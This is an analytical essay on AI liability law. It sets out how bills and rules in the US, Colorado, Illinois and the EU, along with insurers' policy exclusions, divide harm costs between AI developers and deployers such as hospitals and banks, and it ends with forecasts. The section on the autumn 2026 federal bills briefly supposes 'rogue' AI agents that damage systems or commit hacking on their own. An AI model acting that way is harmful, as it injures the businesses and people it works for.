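- If the Chip Security Act becomes law, Nvidia will ask the Commerce Department to accept its own Fleet Intelligence software as proof of location. A request for a government-run ping system instead would refute this.
- The main national trade groups for US banks and utilities will not file comments on any new chip export rule. Car makers are the likeliest of the four industries to do so, and they will write about retaliation or ordinary chips.
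- If Foster introduces his planned bill to require a licence to operate advanced chips, banks or hospitals that run their own chips will ask for an exemption.

The last forecast is the most useful test, because Foster's proposal would put a duty directly on companies that use AI. The system would check the licence before a chip could connect, so a paperwork error could stop a bank's own data centre from working. If banks and hospitals said nothing even about this proposal, having little at stake would no longer explain their silence on chips.

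## What does it predict for who pays when AI causes harm?

Liability affects companies that use AI far more directly than chip controls do. If an AI tool harms someone, the victim may sue the deployer, the developer or both, and one may have to pay what the other avoids. Deployers therefore have a reason to want a strict rule, as long as developers bear the liability.

### A missed diagnosis

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads chest scans. The tool misses a tumour, a radiologist accepts the result, and late treatment costs the patient $2 million. The patient could sue the developer that built the tool, the hospital that deployed it or the radiologist who used it. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' mistakes, so it would often pay for the radiologist's mistake too.

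Under negligence, the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the maker pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care, but the patient still has to prove the defect. If the tool misses 4% of tumours and good radiologists miss 6%, one missed tumour does not make it defective. Courts often ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design.

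| What went wrong | Who pays under negligence | Who pays under strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the tool was as good as any available and everyone was careful | Nobody | Nobody |
| Careful testing failed to reveal that the tool misreads scans from one make of scanner, which a safer design would have avoided | Nobody | The developer |
| The tool flagged the scan as unclear and the radiologist ignored it | The hospital | Not the developer, but the hospital still pays for negligence |
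| The hospital used a tool for adults on children, against the instructions | The hospital | Probably not the developer, but the hospital still pays for negligence |

The rules differ most over the scanner fault, where the patient bears the whole loss under negligence. Negligence is also harder to prove when nobody agrees on what careful AI development looks like, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light. A missed tumour is weaker evidence of fault, because careful doctors also miss tumours.

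Strict liability normally applies to products, and courts have only begun to decide whether AI counts as one. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

Contracts can then shift the cost to other companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. Mondaq describes the same practice and warns deployers that courts are holding AI vendors to account more often.

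### Who should want what

Suppose the tool's mistakes cost $3 million a year in compensation. If the hospital pays, it loses $3 million. If the developer pays and recovers half the money through higher prices, the hospital loses $1.5 million. The hospital might gain even if the developer recovered every dollar, because only the developer can improve the tool. If having to pay led the developer to cut the harm by a third, the hospital would pay at most $2 million, plus whatever the developer charged for the improvement.

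The developer loses $1.5 million if it pays and recovers half, and nothing if the hospital pays, so it should want the hospital to be liable.

If a hospital builds its own AI tool and the tool causes $3 million in damages, the hospital pays whether the law holds the developer or the user liable, because it is both. It gains only from a rule that reduces the total, such as a cap on damages or a safe harbour, which protects companies from some lawsuits if they meet set conditions. A $1 million cap would save it $2 million.

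Owners of creative works are a separate case. When the film studios argued that AI developers can be liable for infringement, they saw themselves mainly as victims.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill in September 2025 that would give deployers most of what they should want, based on the example. Under U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect.

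Deployers would get three protections:

- A court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.
- Developers could not use their contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.
- A deployer that had to pay for the developer's fault could seek the money and its legal costs from the developer.

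In the scanner fault example, the hospital could leave the federal lawsuit and the developer would pay. The patient could probably still sue the hospital for malpractice in state court, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

Some of the terms are much worse for deployers. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer pays in its place, which matters to a company that runs a free model from a foreign developer. A company that designs or owns an AI system for its own use also counts as a developer, so a bank with hundreds of in-house tools would be both developer and deployer.

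The bill would also do little for deployers that are themselves harmed by AI. It covers "harm to business or consumer", but it gives the right to sue only to individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers. Read literally, it would not let a bank sue over an AI agent that damaged its systems.

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center endorsed the bill in an announcement by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objected that the bill's findings treat chatbots as a cause of deaths although no court had yet held a developer liable.

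Banks have asked for something weaker. In July 2026, their trade groups proposed a division of duties that would help a bank get documents from its vendors but would not make a vendor pay the bank's customers.

### The federal bills of autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

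Existing law may not make them liable, though. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an AI agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, and nobody would be liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that courts have few precedents for dividing the blame, because both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

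Two proposals would divide liability differently. Hawley's bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill covers hacking incidents and adds criminal penalties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue.

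A bank that uses AI agents should prefer Trahan's approach. Under Hawley's, a bank that gave an agent access to its payment system without checking what the agent could do might be liable for any resulting harm.

Deployers were not prominent in the debate. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley gave a hospital emergency room and a bank as examples of victims, but the five witnesses came from three AI safety organisations, a law school and the security company Dragos. One witness, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

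A separate Senate draft would override state AI regulation, include negligence and strict liability claims against developers, and create new liabilities for deployers, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Banks have asked for that kind of override, but the draft would also expose them to new liabilities as deployers.

### Colorado's three versions

Colorado has tried several ways of dividing liability. Its 2024 AI Act imposed a duty of care on both developers and deployers to avoid discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and lawmakers tried to revise it before it took effect.

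In August 2025 they came close to a deal on joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect everything from any one of the companies at fault. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. The applicant could collect the full sum from the employer, who would then have to recover $70,000 from the developer. If the developer was bankrupt, the employer would lose that money.

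Among other cases, the proposal applied when the deployer had used the system as the developer intended. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* reports that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Technology Association and TechNet fought it together. The Chamber called the provision "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025), and the Business Software Alliance said the deal "fell short", as Kiowa County Press reported.

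This counts against the simple prediction. Many companies in a state chamber of commerce use AI and few build it, so the Chamber might have welcomed a rule that made developers share the cost. The risk of paying a bankrupt developer's share may explain some of its opposition. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said instead that business, labour and consumer groups had agreed and only "big tech" refused (KUNC (2025)). Both accounts could be true if business groups were divided.

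Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), explains that the law creates no new right to sue but sets out how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law. In the example, the employer would normally owe $30,000 and the developer $70,000.

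According to Byte Back (2026), a developer is not liable if the deployer used the system outside its intended or contracted use. Deployers are protected by a rule that voids some clauses requiring one company to cover another's losses. The state attorney general must usually allow 60 days to fix violations of the new duties.

The Colorado Chamber still wanted amendments, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), but its director had helped negotiate the text, and the first Senate committee approved it unanimously. The bill had changed much more than the Chamber's position had. A lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could still delay the law beyond 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

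### Liability shields

Developers' interests are easiest to see in proposals to protect them from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares these proposals, which give developers immunity in exchange for safeguards, with ordinary liability and with a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers a safe harbour from liability if they disclosed information such as their training data and evaluation methods. According to VentureBeat, professionals who use AI, such as doctors, would have to exercise judgement. If the chest-scan tool's developer had published everything required, the patient might be able to sue only the hospital. Hospitals and doctors are therefore likely to oppose a safe harbour like this unless it protects them too.

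A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier model developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met the bill's other conditions (Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026)). OpenAI supported the bill, as the explanation predicts. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would make developers liable when their models seriously harm children, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

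So not all developers ask for less liability. Anthropic may have expected to meet the standard in SB 3261 more easily than its rivals, or may have thought the rule was right. A hospital has little reason to lobby on either bill, since a single missed diagnosis is not a catastrophe and most of its patients are adults.

### The European Union

The EU has gone further than the United States in making developers pay. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are strictly liable to individuals for death, injury and some other losses caused by a defect. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers cannot use contracts to escape their liability to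 victims.

This suits the hospital, which normally provides a service and so stays under national negligence law. It counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product or makes its own. By contrast, an industrial company such as Siemens that sells a robot with a faulty AI component is liable for the robot, and must try to recover the money from the component's maker. European machine makers therefore have a reason to want more information and better contract terms from AI suppliers, though they have mostly campaigned for fewer duties overall.

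In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Material Tech notes that the proposal covered users of AI as well as developers. A bank that used AI to refuse loans therefore gained from the withdrawal, while the product directive poses little risk to it.

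### Insurers

Insurers deploy AI to handle claims, and they also sell policies that cover harm caused by someone else's AI. As deployers they should want developers to pay for harm, but to price their policies they need above all to know who will pay.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals that use the same AI tool, and nobody knows whether courts will hold hospitals liable for its mistakes. If one ruling settles the question for all of them, and liability would cost $3 million per hospital, the insurer will owe either nothing or $3 billion. Ordinary malpractice claims are easier to insure because errors at different hospitals are mostly independent.

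The industry has responded by changing its policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that most American insurers use. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported in October 2025 that ISO was filing new forms in many states, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026. Each form is optional for the insurer:

| Form | Harm it excludes when it arises from generative AI |
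|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under policies that cover a company's products and finished work |

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. That wording might cover a tool that only answers "tumour" or "no tumour". But a hospital would normally claim on its separate malpractice insurance for a missed diagnosis, so the forms probably matter more to the tool's developer.

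The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for three other kinds of policy, covering company directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. It applies to claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. It also applies to a policyholder's failure to spot AI-made content from a third party, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

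In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers were using the ISO forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, said insurers without exclusions might refuse to cover a company at all. Alana McMullin, an insurance-disputes lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought competition might hold some insurers back, since customers could prefer a policy without the exclusion. Others might charge extra to cover the risk. Insurance News reports that the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication of how widely the forms are used.

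Specialist insurers have started to sell the cover that the exclusions remove. Testudo covers injury, property damage, faulty output, infringement and data leaks for companies that use a vendor's generative AI. It does not yet cover companies that develop AI products or customise a general model. Munich Re and Armilla also offer AI cover. The law firm Fenwick compares this to cyber insurance, where insurers first covered hacking by accident under ordinary policies, then excluded it, then sold it separately.

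Insurers have good reasons to ask lawmakers for clearer liability rules, but there is little sign that they are campaigning for them. The trade press describes them filing new forms with state insurance regulators and talking to customers, rather than lobbying for a particular AI liability law. They may not need one, since excluding AI-related losses from their policies works much like a carve-out, without legislation. The cost then falls back on the companies that use AI, giving them a stronger reason to ask for developer liability than they had before 2026.

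### Trial lawyers and business groups

By the test used for the other industries, trial lawyers have an AI plan, but the American Association for Justice, which represents them, has not softened its position. Trial lawyers usually earn a share of what their clients win, and a large AI developer can pay more than a small clinic can. A rule that made developers pay would also cost law firms little, even though they use AI.

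Business groups that campaign against lawsuits have an equally long record. The American Tort Reform Association dates from 1986 and the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform from 1998. The explanation predicts that as more of their members use AI, these groups will tolerate developer liability, provided it protects deployers. The state chambers' positions give this prediction little support. CalChamber opposed liability for frontier developers in 2024, and the Colorado Chamber sided with the technology groups in 2025.

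One reason may be that a general business group opposes any new way to sue, because the next bill could target its other members. Developers are also members, and they probably care more about these bills than a retailer with one chatbot does. Olson's work on trade associations suggests that the developers will therefore get their way.

### Forecasts to the end of 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and plan to take up company liability for AI after January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). If a committee considers a bill that makes developers liable and lets courts dismiss deployers from lawsuits, there is perhaps a 75% chance that a national association of hospitals, banks or retailers will ask the committee to keep or widen the protection for deployers. The prediction fails if the associations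 that comment ask only for the removal of developers' liability.

The US Chamber of Commerce will very probably (90%) oppose any such bill that gives individuals a new right to sue, even one that exempts deployers completely. If the Chamber supported one, that would be the clearest sign yet that members' use of AI can change an old position on lawsuits. The American Association for Justice is even more likely to oppose a federal safe harbour for developers.

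If Colorado's new law takes effect, there is an 85% chance that no statewide business group will ask for joint and several liability in the 2027 session. Hospitals or employers might ask for it if developers' contracts still leave them with most of the cost.

Verisk will probably (60%) publish standard wording that restores some coverage for generative AI, usually for an extra premium, as insurers did for cyber risks. If it issues only broader exclusions, policyholders will have more reason to push to make AI developers liable, and their trade associations will probably become more active on the federal bills.
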